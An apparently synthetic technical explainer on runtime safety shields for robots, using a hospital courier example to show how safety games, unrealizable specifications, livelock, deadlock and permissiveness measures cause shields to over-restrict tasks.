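# Over-restriction, deadlock and unrealizable constraints in shielded robot task execution

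## What a shield does and how it can stop a task

A shield is a runtime component that sits between a robot's decision-making software, called the policy, and its motors. It allows only actions after which the robot can still follow its safety rules. The policy may be a hand-written planner or a neural network that learned by trial and error. Nothing has to be proved about the policy, because the safety guarantee comes from the shield, which relies on a list of rules and a model of how the robot and its surroundings can move.

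A robot can keep most safety rules by never moving, so a shield can enforce those rules and still stop the task. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes the limiting case, a shield that permits only the action "halt". This shield has a computed risk of zero from any start that is not already unsafe, and the paper calls it "safe and useless". Real shields fall between this one and no shield at all.

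Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a traffic-light controller at a crossing, which is too complex to verify as a whole, and attaches a small circuit that enforces a few rules, such as never showing green both ways. The circuit must meet two requirements. Correctness means that the combined system always obeys the rules, and minimum interference means that the circuit changes an output only where it must, and as little as it can. Some older enforcement methods halted the offending program, but a hardware shield can't do that because it must produce an output at every tick of the clock. Much the same holds for a robot, because standing still is also an action and is sometimes dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at the AAAI conference in 2018) applied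 the method to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

Roboticists use the word "shield" more loosely. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that in robotics it usually means a safety filter, a controller that changes continuous motor commands as little as needed to stay in a safe set. A shield in the narrower sense picks from a finite list of actions, which makes it much easier to see how a task gets stuck.

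### Masking and replacing

A pre-shield acts before the policy chooses, limiting it to a list of permitted actions, in practice by masking out the others. A post-shield acts after the policy chooses, passing on safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that masking leaves the final decision with the policy but needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Replacement is easier to add and works even on a trained policy that takes no account of the shield.

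*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both kinds of shield from the same set, which contains every action in each situation after which the robot can still follow the rules. A task that can't be completed using only these actions is therefore impossible under either kind of shield.

The choice of replacement action can still stall a task. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield substitutes an arbitrary but fixed safe action. If that action is "wait", a policy that keeps proposing a blocked route will wait forever, even if the shield would have permitted a detour. They also describe a milder version, in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that lets the user choose the substitute, which can be the least risky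 action, the safe action that the policy rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking.

### Rules, goals and a hospital courier

A shield enforces safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Formally, every behaviour that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If a robot must never collide with anything, for example, a single collision breaks the rule whatever the robot does afterwards. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as reaching the goal. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove a violation, because the robot might still reach the goal later. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. "Reach the target eventually" is liveness, but "reach the target within 30 minutes", an example from Könighofer and colleagues, is safety, because a robot that has not reached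 the target after 30 minutes has already broken the rule.

For example, a courier robot might have to carry medicine from a hospital's Dock to its Ward. It can go through the Corridor or the Passage, and either route takes one move to enter and another to leave. In each step, the environment first determines whether a person is in the Corridor. The robot sees the result and then moves to a neighbouring place or waits.

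Designers usually write requirements of this sort in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time. An LTL formula is true or false of an endless sequence of snapshots. For the courier, take one snapshot after every move, the environment's and the robot's alike. Following the definitions in the survey by Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, "always" ($G$) demands that something hold in every snapshot, "eventually" ($F$) that it hold in at least one, and "next" ($X$) that it hold in the following one. "Until" ($U$) demands that one thing hold in every snapshot before another comes true, and that the other does come true. Three formulas for the courier:

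- $G\,\neg(\mathit{corridor} \wedge \mathit{person})$: the robot is never in the Corridor while a person is there. This is the strict corridor rule.
- $F\,\mathit{ward}$: the robot eventually reaches the Ward. This is the goal.
- $G F\,\neg\mathit{person}$: at every point there is still a later moment when the Corridor is clear, so it is clear again and again.

The passage rule has the same form as the corridor rule and says that the robot must never be in the Passage while carrying medicine. The formula about the clear Corridor is an environment assumption, which states a limit on what people, objects or other machines will do and places no requirement on the robot. If the assumption fails, any guarantee that depends on it no longer holds. The specification consists of the safety rules, the goal and the environment assumptions.

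### Planning ahead as a game

A shield has to look beyond the robot's next action, because a violation can become unavoidable well before it happens. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must hold each new setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six more litres could flow in before the valve can be closed.

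To plan ahead in this way, the designer treats the situation as a game between the robot and its environment. The environment plays as an opponent, even though hospital visitors aren't trying to obstruct a courier, because the guarantee should cover every move the model permits, however unlikely. The order of moves determines what the robot can react to. In the games of Bloem and colleagues, the environment moves first in each step, as it does in the courier example, while Könighofer and colleagues let the robot move first.

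The robot wins if no play ever breaks a safety rule. The winning region is the set of states from which it can manage this whatever the environment does, and one finds it by working backwards. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Collect every position in which the robot has broken a rule. Call this set $A_0$.
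2. Add each position where the environment moves next and has at least one move into the set.
3. Add each position where the robot moves next and has only moves into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new comes in. Whatever remains outside is the winning region.

In symbols, with $V_E$ for the positions where the environment moves and $V_R$ for those where the robot does,

$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{v \in V_E : \mathrm{Succ}(v) \cap A_i \neq \emptyset\} \cup \{v \in V_R : \mathrm{Succ}(v) \subseteq A_i\},$$

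where $\mathrm{Succ}(v)$ is the set of positions one move away from $v$. A position in $A_i$ is one from which the environment can force a breach in at most $i$ moves. The asymmetry carries the whole idea: one bad option is enough for the environment, while the robot is lost only when all its options are bad. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, though the graph itself can be enormous.

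The shield then permits an action exactly when it leads to a position in the winning region. The robot always has at least one such action while it is inside that region, so Alshiekh and colleagues can prove that their shield never runs out of permitted actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls shields with this property "non-blocking". The proof requires that the robot start inside the winning region and that the world behave as the model allows. Much of the trouble with shields occurs when these conditions fail.

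### Solving the courier

Under the strict corridor rule and the passage rule, the set $A_0$ holds every position with the robot in the Corridor beside a person, and every position with the robot and its medicine in the Passage. The first round adds the robot in an empty Corridor with the environment about to move, because a person may step in before the robot gets out. From the Dock, the robot can enter the Corridor or the Passage, which both lead into the set, or it can wait, which keeps it outside. One move that stays outside is enough to keep the Dock out of the set, so the next round adds nothing and the procedure stops.

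The winning region therefore contains the Dock and the Ward, but no permitted way from one to the other. It also contains one position in which the robot is about to leave the Corridor and no person is there, but the robot could only reach it through the position removed in the first round. At the Dock, the shield permits only waiting. The result is livelock, in which the robot always has a permitted action but never reaches its goal. Even if the Corridor stays empty all night, the shield keeps the robot out because someone could come in.

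Suppose the hospital tries to get the courier moving by adding a rule that it must leave the Dock within three steps. A deadline is a safety property, so it becomes part of the game, and each position now also records how many steps have passed. We can work backwards from the third step, with the courier still at the Dock. Waiting breaks the deadline, the Passage breaks the passage rule, and the Corridor either breaks the corridor rule at once or leads to a position where a person can make the robot break it. Every move leads into the set of losing positions, so the third step at the Dock is lost. The second step is then lost too, because waiting leads only to the third, and the first is lost for the same reason. The starting position is therefore outside the winning region, and no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues note more generally that a shield cannot be computed where no safe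 action exists, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

An engineer might still install a cruder filter that checks only whether the next action would immediately break a rule. It would let the courier wait twice. At the third step, with a person in the Corridor, it would reach deadlock, a state in which the filter permits no action, not even waiting.

The specification with the deadline is unrealizable, which means that some allowed behaviour of the environment can force the robot to break it. One such behaviour is keeping a person in the Corridor at every step. A rule for the environment's moves that defeats every strategy of the robot is called a counterstrategy. The specification is still satisfiable, because the courier could cross in two steps and keep every rule if nobody ever came. If medicine were also banned from the Corridor, the specification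 would be unsatisfiable, which means that the robot could not meet it whatever the environment did.

The corridor, passage and deadline rules form an unrealizable core, which means that they cannot all be met, but dropping any one of them removes the conflict. We cannot determine mathematically which rule to drop. The hospital could make the deadline a soft rule, which the robot may break for a stated penalty, and keep the corridor rule as a hard rule, which it may never break. Or the robot could escalate by handing the decision to a nurse authorized to make it.

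There is also a gentler repair. Replace the strict corridor rule with "do not enter the Corridor while a person is seen there":

$$G\big((\mathit{person} \wedge \neg\mathit{corridor}) \rightarrow X\,\neg\mathit{corridor}\big).$$

Now a person who steps in after the robot causes no breach. The Corridor joins the winning region, and without the deadline the courier can wait at the Dock until the Corridor is clear, enter, and move on to the Ward on the next step even if someone has walked in. Delivery depends on the environment assumption that the Corridor is clear again and again. Without it, a person who never leaves keeps the courier at the Dock forever. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, analyse almost the same case, in which a robot may not pass through one region while it senses a person, and the environment keeps the person sensor switched on. Even with the assumption,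 restoring the three-step deadline makes the specification unrealizable again, because the assumption does not guarantee that the Corridor will be clear during the first three steps.

The weaker rule lets a robot and a person share the Corridor for a moment, so a shield that enforces it does not guarantee the original rule. Game solving cannot determine whether this is acceptable, because that depends on the robot's speed and weight and on who walks there.

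### Four ways to stop a task

Over-restriction means blocking actions that could have been allowed in the real situation without breaking the safety requirement. A maximally permissive shield blocks only the actions it must, but its model determines which those are. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible by constructing, for any blocked action, a world consistent with the model in which that action carries some chance of a breach. The actual hospital may not be that world. If the Corridor doors lock at night, the strict shield still blocks a crossing that nobody could disturb, even though the shield is provably minimal. Once the rules tolerate a small probability of breach, a shield that is both safe and maximally permissive may not exist, according to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

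Restriction also varies in degree, and often slows a task without stopping it. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone had to avoid buildings while wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell of the map. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings. The shield that allowed no risk made it fly around them, which lowered its final reward. Whether that detour counts as over-restriction depends on how much risk the operator was willing to accept.

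An operator can observe deadlock more easily than livelock during a run. Deadlock occurs at a definite moment, when the robot's list of permitted actions is empty. An operator watching from outside can never be certain of livelock, because no finite record can refute a liveness property. A courier that has stood at the Dock for an hour may be stuck or may be about to leave. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a conflict from real traffic rules. Singapore's driving handbooks advise a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and forbid crossing a solid double white line. An autonomous vehicle behind a badly parked car in a narrow lane cannot pass without breaking one of these rules. It can obey both by stopping, but then it is stuck there until the parked car moves.

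Unrealizability is a property of the specification, so a designer can discover it before the robot moves. The designer computes the winning region for the whole specification, including the goal, and checks whether the starting state lies inside it. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no strategy can ensure the specification from a state outside this region. Raman and Kress-Gazit divide the resulting failures into deadlock and livelock. The strict courier's safety rules, for example, are realizable on their own, but adding the goal makes the specification unrealizable.

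A robot can livelock or deadlock even when its specification is realizable. Livelock can occur under the weaker corridor rule because the shield still permits waiting when the Corridor is clear, so an idle policy can wait forever without breaking a safety rule. Deadlock can occur if the world departs from the model and pushes the robot out of the winning region. The robot then needs a fallback, which is the behaviour the designer has prepared for when the shield has no action left to permit.

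Many designers prefer to rule out deadlock from the start by making "wait" legal in every state. This works for a machine that can stand still safely, because it always has a permitted action, but it doesn't prevent livelock. To make waiting always legal, the hospital would have to exempt the courier from the three-step deadline. The courier would then wait at the Dock with the medicine on board, as it did under the strict rules.

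## Measuring how much a shield restricts

A shield that enforces the weaker corridor rule restricts the courier less than one that enforces the strict rule. We can tell without numbers, because the weaker shield permits everything the strict one does and more.

In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) compare strategies by the sets of behaviours they allow, where a behaviour is a complete run of the robot and its environment. One shield is at least as permissive as another if it allows every behaviour that the other allows. These strategies must be able to permit more than one action at a time, so later papers call them multi-strategies. A multi-strategy assigns each history a non-empty set of permitted actions, and it wins if every run that follows it meets the requirement. A shield that never runs out of permitted actions is a multi-strategy.

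Set inclusion does not rank every pair of shields. Suppose the hospital drops the passage rule, and one shield lets the courier use only the Corridor while another lets it use only the Passage. Each allows a delivery that the other forbids, so neither is more permissive.

### A most permissive shield for safety, but not for liveness

For safety rules alone, the shield that permits every action keeping the robot in the winning region is a winning multi-strategy that includes all the others. If two shields each keep the robot in that region, a shield that permits every action either of them permits also keeps it there.

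A most permissive shield is no longer guaranteed to exist once the requirement includes reaching a goal. Suppose nobody enters the Corridor all night, and the shield must guarantee delivery as well as safety. One shield could permit a single wait at the Dock and then require the robot to cross. Others could permit two waits, or a thousand, and still guarantee delivery. A most permissive shield would have to allow everything these shields allow, so after any number of waits it would have to permit one more. It would then permit waiting forever and no longer guarantee delivery. Whatever limit the designer sets, raising it by one wait gives a more permissive shield that still guarantees delivery.

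Bernet and colleagues work with parity games, which can express liveness as well as safety. Each position has a numerical priority, and by the usual convention the robot wins if the smallest priority that keeps recurring is even. They show that such a game may have no winning strategy that allows all the behaviours of the others, but always has one that allows all the behaviours of the memoryless winning strategies, which choose by the current position alone. At night the courier's only memoryless winning strategy is to go straight across, because a memoryless strategy that waits at the Dock once will wait there every time. A shield can therefore be "permissive" in their sense without letting the courier wait even once.

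Control engineers met the same question earlier in supervisory control, a theory Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. A supervisor watches the events in a machine and can disable some of them, but not others, such as breakdowns. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can be read as a supervisor of this kind, and *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) sets out the formal connection between the two fields. Supervisory control usually has a weaker progress requirement, that the machine can always still complete its task. A most permissive supervisor exists for this requirement, but it lets the courier wait all night, because the way to the Ward stays open.

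### Putting a price on blocked actions

Where set inclusion gives no ranking, one can charge the strategy for each action it blocks. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, give every move $(q,q')$ a weight $w(q,q')$, which the strategy pays each time the robot is at $q$ and the strategy blocks the move to $q'$. The penalty of a winning run $\rho$ is the long-run average of these payments:

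$$\mathrm{penalty}(\rho) = \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\substack{k<n \\ \rho(k)\in V_R}} \ \sum_{q' \text{ blocked at step } k} w(\rho(k),q').$$

Here $\rho(k)$ is the position at step $k$ and $V_R$ is the set of positions where the robot moves. A run that fails the requirement has infinite penalty, and the penalty of a strategy is the highest penalty over all runs it allows. A strategy with a lower penalty is more permissive. Designers can give higher weights to the actions they care about more.

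With this measure there is always a best multi-strategy, even for liveness, though it can be an odd one. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which the robot must visit a certain state again and again but can also idle in a loop, and blocking the loop carries a penalty of 2. A courier that makes repeated deliveries and may wait at the Dock between them is in the same position. If the shield blocks waiting once every $k$ moves, the average penalty is about $2/k$. If $k$ grows without limit from one delivery to the next, the courier still delivers infinitely often and the average penalty falls to 0. The most permissive strategy therefore makes the courier take longer and longer over each delivery, and it needs unlimited memory to keep count. A shield with finite memory has to put a fixed bound on the waiting, which keeps its average penalty above 0.

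Scoring shields by their worst run can also hide differences between them. Suppose we score the two corridor shields by their safety rules alone, with a weight of 1 on every move. At the Dock, the strict shield blocks the Corridor and the Passage, so its penalty is 2 at each of the robot's turns. The weaker shield's penalty is only 1 when the Corridor is clear, but in its worst run a person stands there forever and the penalty is also 2 at each turn. The two shields therefore get the same score, although set inclusion ranks them correctly and only the weaker one ever lets the medicine through.

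An average is also unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, so it is a poor fit for a single delivery. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) instead adds up the penalties along the run and tracks the route cost alongside them. In its worked example, a multi-strategy that allows every move has penalty 0 but permits a run that never reaches the target. The lowest penalty of any winning multi-strategy is 2, and the lowest route cost that can be guaranteed with that penalty is 16.

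Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extend penalties to models with chance. They write $\psi(s,a)$ for the penalty on blocking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta(s)$ for the set of actions that the multi-strategy $\theta$ allows there. Their static penalty adds up every block in the model:

$$\mathrm{pen}_{\mathrm{sta}}(\theta) = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{a \notin \theta(s)} \psi(s,a).$$

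Their dynamic penalty counts a block only when the robot runs into it:

$$\mathrm{pen}_{\mathrm{dyn}}(\theta) = \sup_{\sigma,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \ \sum_{a \notin \theta(s_t)} \psi(s_t,a)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the robot's strategies that keep to $\theta$, $\pi$ over the environment's strategies, and the inner sum covers only states in which the robot chooses. A block in a storeroom that the courier can never reach raises the static penalty and leaves the dynamic one alone.

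In one example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way, and the expected number of moves to the target must not exceed 5. The robot can go south and then east, which takes 3.5 moves on average, or east and then south, which takes 5. A multi-strategy can allow both routes if it blocks the move back north from the southern location, which incurs a static penalty of 1. If the limit rises to 16 moves, it doesn't need to block anything. With the limit still at 5, it can also lift the restriction at random, with probability 0.3 at each visit, which reduces the penalty to 0.7. These penalties are meant for comparing multi-strategies of the same model and may mean nothing on their own.

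Randomised blocking also brings back the problem of waiting. Dräger and colleagues describe a state with two actions, one that stays and one that leaves, where the robot must eventually leave. A multi-strategy that blocks staying with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step incurs a static penalty of $\varepsilon$, and the robot still leaves with probability 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the penalty, but $\varepsilon = 0$ permits staying forever, so no best randomised multi-strategy exists. If the courier waits whenever it may, it would stay at the Dock for $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, or 1,000 steps if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001.

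Without randomisation, a best multi-strategy exists whenever some multi-strategy meets the requirement, because there are only finitely many memoryless ones. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Dräger and colleagues use a standard optimisation solver, which produces a series of multi-strategies that all meet the requirement and block less and less. An engineer who runs out of time can stop the solver and use the latest one.

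### Four risky steps

All these measures apply only to strategies that meet their requirement. When the requirement is a limit on risk, it is unclear how permitting a single action affects it. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that takes four steps. At each step it can choose a safe action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure may be at most 0.1, so a policy that takes the risky action at most once is acceptable. Whether the shield should permit the risky action at the second step therefore depends on what the robot does at the other steps.

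It could judge each step afresh. The risky action then passes, because after it the robot can still play safe to the end, and the risk from this step on is just 0.1. But the same reasoning applies at every step. A policy that takes the risky action each time fails with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

more than three times the limit, and the shield never intervenes.

The shield could instead track past risk and permit the risky action only if the robot has not yet taken it, which keeps the total risk within 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues object that such strategies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the robot because of risks it has already survived.

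The shield could instead forbid the risky action altogether, which works here because a safe action is always available. The authors warn that in general this leads to situations where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist, for instance when each available action carries some risk.

Könighofer and colleagues judge each step afresh. Their objection to memory is fair when only future risk matters, because a robot that survived the first step faces a risk of only 0.1 at the second. But an operator who sets a limit of 0.1 probably means it to cover the whole mission. Over 1,000 missions, such an operator expects at most 100 failures, while a robot that takes every risk this shield permits would have about 344. The gap would widen on longer missions, with the probability of failure reaching about 0.88 after 20 steps.

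Probabilistic shields usually calculate risk over only a fixed number of steps. If an accident has even a tiny fixed probability at each step, it will eventually happen with probability 1, so a limit on risk over unlimited time would make the shield almost as strict as one that allows no risk.

A shield can also compare each action with the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes a common design, the $\delta$-shield, which blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest achievable risk. Where the robot could avoid all risk, the lowest risk is zero, so the $\delta$-shield blocks every risky action, whatever multiple the designer picks. This happened on all the paper's benchmarks.

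### Safe, permissive, or saturated

The same paper examines the strongest guarantees a shield could give. It models the robot's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, and sets a limit $\nu$ on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. The shield may use the whole history. Strong safety means that every policy, once shielded, stays within the limit. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that already stays within the limit. When $\nu = 0$, the classical shield has both properties.

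For any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield that is both safe and strongly permissive. The proof uses an MDP with five states. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the first move takes the robot to a left or right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and an action that certainly ends in failure. A policy that fails in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, so a strongly permissive shield must allow both such policies. But each run visits only one room, so the shield must also allow a policy that fails in both rooms, and therefore fails with probability 1. The same problem arose with the courier's waits, where each policy was acceptable but a shield that allowed them all also allowed an unacceptable mixture.

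A shield can escape this by assuming the worst about everything it can't see. The paper's pessimistic shield starts from the policy most likely to fail and gives credit for each choice that is safer. Write $V_{\max}(s)$ for the highest probability of failure that any policy could produce from state $s$, and $Q_{\max}(s,d)$ for the same quantity once the robot has made choice $d$. The shield permits a choice if

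$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\big) \ \ge\ V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu,$$

where $s_k$ and $d_k$ are the state and choice at step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to that step, and the sum includes the choice under consideration. If the inequality fails, the robot is limited to the safest actions.

In the four-step example, the worst policy fails with probability 0.344, which is 0.244 above the limit. Safe choices at the first three steps earn credits of 0.073, 0.081 and 0.090, which total 0.244. The pessimistic shield therefore permits the risky action only at the fourth step, and only if the first three actions were safe. It is strongly safe, but it blocks a policy that takes its one acceptable risk at the start. In the paper's experiments, it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

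The paper also defines an optimistic shield, which assumes the best case for anything unobserved and adds up the risk the robot has taken so far. In the four-step example, it permits one risky action at any step, which is exactly what the limit allows. In the two-room example, it permits the failing action in both rooms, so it is strongly permissive but not strongly safe.

Saturated shields lie between the two. A saturated shield is strongly safe, and no safe shield allows all the same policies plus others. The paper proves that every MDP has a saturated shield, but there are usually many, and set inclusion does not rank them. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield permits the failing action only in the left room and another only in the right. Others split the risk, permitting it with probability up to $p$ in the left room and $1-p$ in the right, for any $p$ between 0 and 1.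 The mathematics can't determine which to use. A designer who expects useful work in the left room would favour permitting the action there.

No known algorithm produces a saturated shield directly, but a shield can be brought closer to saturation step by step. The paper's method starts from the classical shield and goes through a log of choices proposed by the robot's policy. It permits each new choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still stays within $\nu$. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later. The method also works during operation, but only if the shield permits new choices after a run ends. If it updated immediately, it would permit the failing action in whichever room the robot had entered, and the total risk would again be 1.

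On the paper's biggest benchmark, a drone delivery model with about 87,000 states, the classical shield permitted 16.0% of the choices of a greedy agent trained for reward without regard to safety. With the probability of failure limited to 0.2, the shield built from a log permitted 74.3%, and the agent reached the limit, failing with probability 0.200. A version that ignored the history still permitted only 16.0%. With a limit of 0.01, no safe shield permitted more than the classical one.

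This takes data, time and memory. In most of the benchmarks, the shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. The constructed shields used up to about 430 MB of memory, compared with at most about 10 MB for the classical shield. The version that updates between runs answered at least 700 queries a second, compared with 2,200 or more for the classical shield. That is fast enough for a robot that makes a few decisions a second. All these shields also need an accurate model of probabilities, which is probably the harder requirement to meet.

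### What experiments measure

Few experimenters can list every behaviour that a shield allows, so they measure what happens in test runs. Four measures are common:

- The intervention rate is the share of the policy's proposed actions that the shield blocks or replaces.
- The change in task success is the success rate with the shield minus the success rate of the same policy on the same tasks without it.
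- The share of safe tasks wrongly blocked is the number of tasks that the shield makes impossible, although the robot could have done them safely, divided by the number of all tasks that it could have done safely. Someone has to judge which tasks are safe, which is a large part of the work with robots that take instructions in ordinary language.
- The time-out rate is the share of runs that reach a time limit before the robot either finishes or fails. Livelock shows up here, although a time-out can't prove it.

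The strict courier shows how much these measures can differ. In a hypothetical set of 100 night runs, each limited to one hour, nobody enters the Corridor and the shield replaces any blocked action with waiting. An eager policy proposes moving to the Corridor whenever the courier is at the Dock, while an idle policy always proposes waiting.

| Measure | Eager policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 100% | 0% |
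| Change in task success | −100 percentage points | 0 |
| Safe tasks wrongly blocked | 100% | 100% |
| Time-outs | 100% | 100% |

Both columns use the same shield, which forbids every delivery. With the idle policy, the shield never intervenes, and the policy would time out with a success rate of zero even without it. Only the share of wrongly blocked tasks shows the restriction under both policies, because it depends on what the shield permits rather than what the policy tries.

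Trained agents show the same effect. On the 87,000-state drone model, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* tested the classical shield with three agents. The shield intervened on 84.0% of the greedy agent's choices, 23.8% of a random agent's choices, and 1.3% of the choices of a timid agent, which had learned to prefer safe actions. The last figure alone could make the shield look very permissive.

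Training can also lower the intervention rate without making the shield less restrictive, because a policy that learns with the shield in place may stop proposing the actions it blocks. A pre-shield masks actions before the policy chooses, so its intervention rate is always zero, and one has to count the masked actions instead. A high rate can overstate how much the shield restricts the task. If a courier proposes going through the same blocked door 1,000 times, the count rises by 1,000, even though a single detour might have got it to the Ward.

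## Why shields block safe actions, and how to loosen them

The strict courier shield blocks safe crossings at night because its model includes a danger that doesn't exist in the real hospital. A coarse map, a poor view of the surroundings or a badly written rule can also make a shield block safe actions. Designers can correct each of these problems, but the safety guarantee then usually depends on an assumption, a probability or an estimate that may be wrong.

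### Treating the environment as an opponent

In a safety game, an event that happens once in a million steps restricts the robot as much as one that happens daily. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that flies north or east in a wind that can push it northeast. The shield must keep the drone out of any cell with a building diagonally ahead, because the wind can turn either move from there into a crash. It must also keep the drone out of some cells two or three moves away, from which the wind could force a crash.

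One remedy is to add an environment assumption. If the hospital locks the Corridor doors at night, the designer can assume that nobody enters and remove from the game any move in which someone does. The strict shield then lets the courier cross. But if a cleaner has a key, the assumption is false, and the shield no longer guarantees that the courier and a person are never in the Corridor together.

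The designer can also replace the opponent with probabilities. Suppose a person steps into an empty Corridor with probability 0.01 at each step. The courier faces this risk once per crossing, so a shield that allows a risk of 0.02 per delivery would permit the crossing. Over 1,000 deliveries, the hospital should expect about ten breaches of the strict rule, whereas the original shield would prevent them all by blocking every delivery.

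Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone flying in wind. The drone could fly between the buildings when the shield's risk limit was 0.03 or 0.05, but had to take a long detour when the limit was zero. The limit also affected how well the drone learned. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high crash risk. The two looser shields kept it slightly farther from the buildings.

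The drone learned faster and collected more reward with either of the looser shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The looser shields removed the most dangerous routes from its search but left most of its choices open. However, stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training.

The experimenters set the wind themselves, so they knew its probabilities, but a real operator would have to estimate them. The shield also applies its limit separately at each step, as in the four-step example, so a limit of 0.03 does not cap the risk of the whole flight at 0.03.

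A shield that assumes an opponent does not always make the robot perform worse. In another simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield assumed that a second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never crashed, learned in a fraction of the time that an unshielded one needed, and ended with a similar reward. Pranger and Könighofer report a similar benefit in a grid world with a pursuer. The shield handled avoidance there, which let the policy focus on its task. Performance probably suffers little where the map leaves room for a detour, which the courier doesn't have.

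### Coarse maps

To compute a shield for a robot that moves continuously, designers often divide its surroundings into a grid. To be safe, they treat a whole cell as blocked if an obstacle covers any part of it. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, point out that such a shield is maximally permissive only for the grid. It may rule out safe positions, and the method sometimes finds no shield even though one exists.

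The courier's map treats the entire Corridor as one cell, so a person at the far end counts as right beside the robot. If the designer divided the Corridor into ten sections, the rule could require a gap of two sections rather than an empty Corridor. But the model would then need 110 combinations of robot and person positions instead of two, because the robot could be in any of the ten sections and the person could be in any of the ten or absent.

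Corsi and colleagues measured how long it took to prepare shields for a simulated wheeled robot. Preparation took about three minutes on their coarsest grid and 19 minutes on their finest, which had about four times as many cells.

A finer grid preserves the guarantee but needs sensors that can distinguish the smaller cells. If the courier's camera can detect only that someone is in the Corridor, dividing the Corridor into sections doesn't help.

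### What the robot cannot see

When a robot can't observe everything, the shield can keep a list of every situation the robot might be in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), the shield updates this list after every action and observation, discarding the situations that the observation rules out. It permits an action only if the robot can still follow the rules whatever it observes next and whichever listed situation is the real one. A single possibility that fails this test blocks the action, however unlikely it is.

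Suppose a closed fire door hides the Corridor, and the rule forbids entering while anyone is inside, seen or unseen. The list of possible states then includes both an empty and an occupied Corridor, so the courier must wait. A camera beyond the door could rule out the occupied case and permit the crossing. In one simulation by Carr and colleagues, the robot can use a step to scan its surroundings for this purpose. At one point the shield blocked moves south and east, and the robot scanned instead.

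The model must include every event that can happen. If it also includes impossible events, a shield that only avoids bad states remains safe but becomes stricter. Designers can loosen it by deleting those events, but the guarantee fails if one of them turns out to be possible. When the shield must also keep the goal reachable, Carr and colleagues require the model to include exactly the events that are possible, because otherwise the shield could rely on a route that doesn't exist.

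Better sensors can also loosen a shield. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tested a simulated robot whose laser scanner could not see obstacles hidden behind others (*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Allowing for everything that might be hidden would have made the shield more restrictive, so they gave it the exact position of every obstacle. A simulation can easily supply these positions, but a hospital would have to install cameras and rely on them.

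### Shields that adapt to newly found obstacles

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes. A shield computed in advance would have to block every place that might contain an obstacle, and computing a new shield at every step is slow. Corsi and colleagues compute their dynamic shields in two stages.

Before the robot starts, the method computes one shield for each cell in the robot's field of view, assuming that the cell contains an obstacle. The coarsest grid has 400 cells for the robot's position, so it needs 400 shields. A separate shield for every combination of obstacles would require $2^{400}$ shields.

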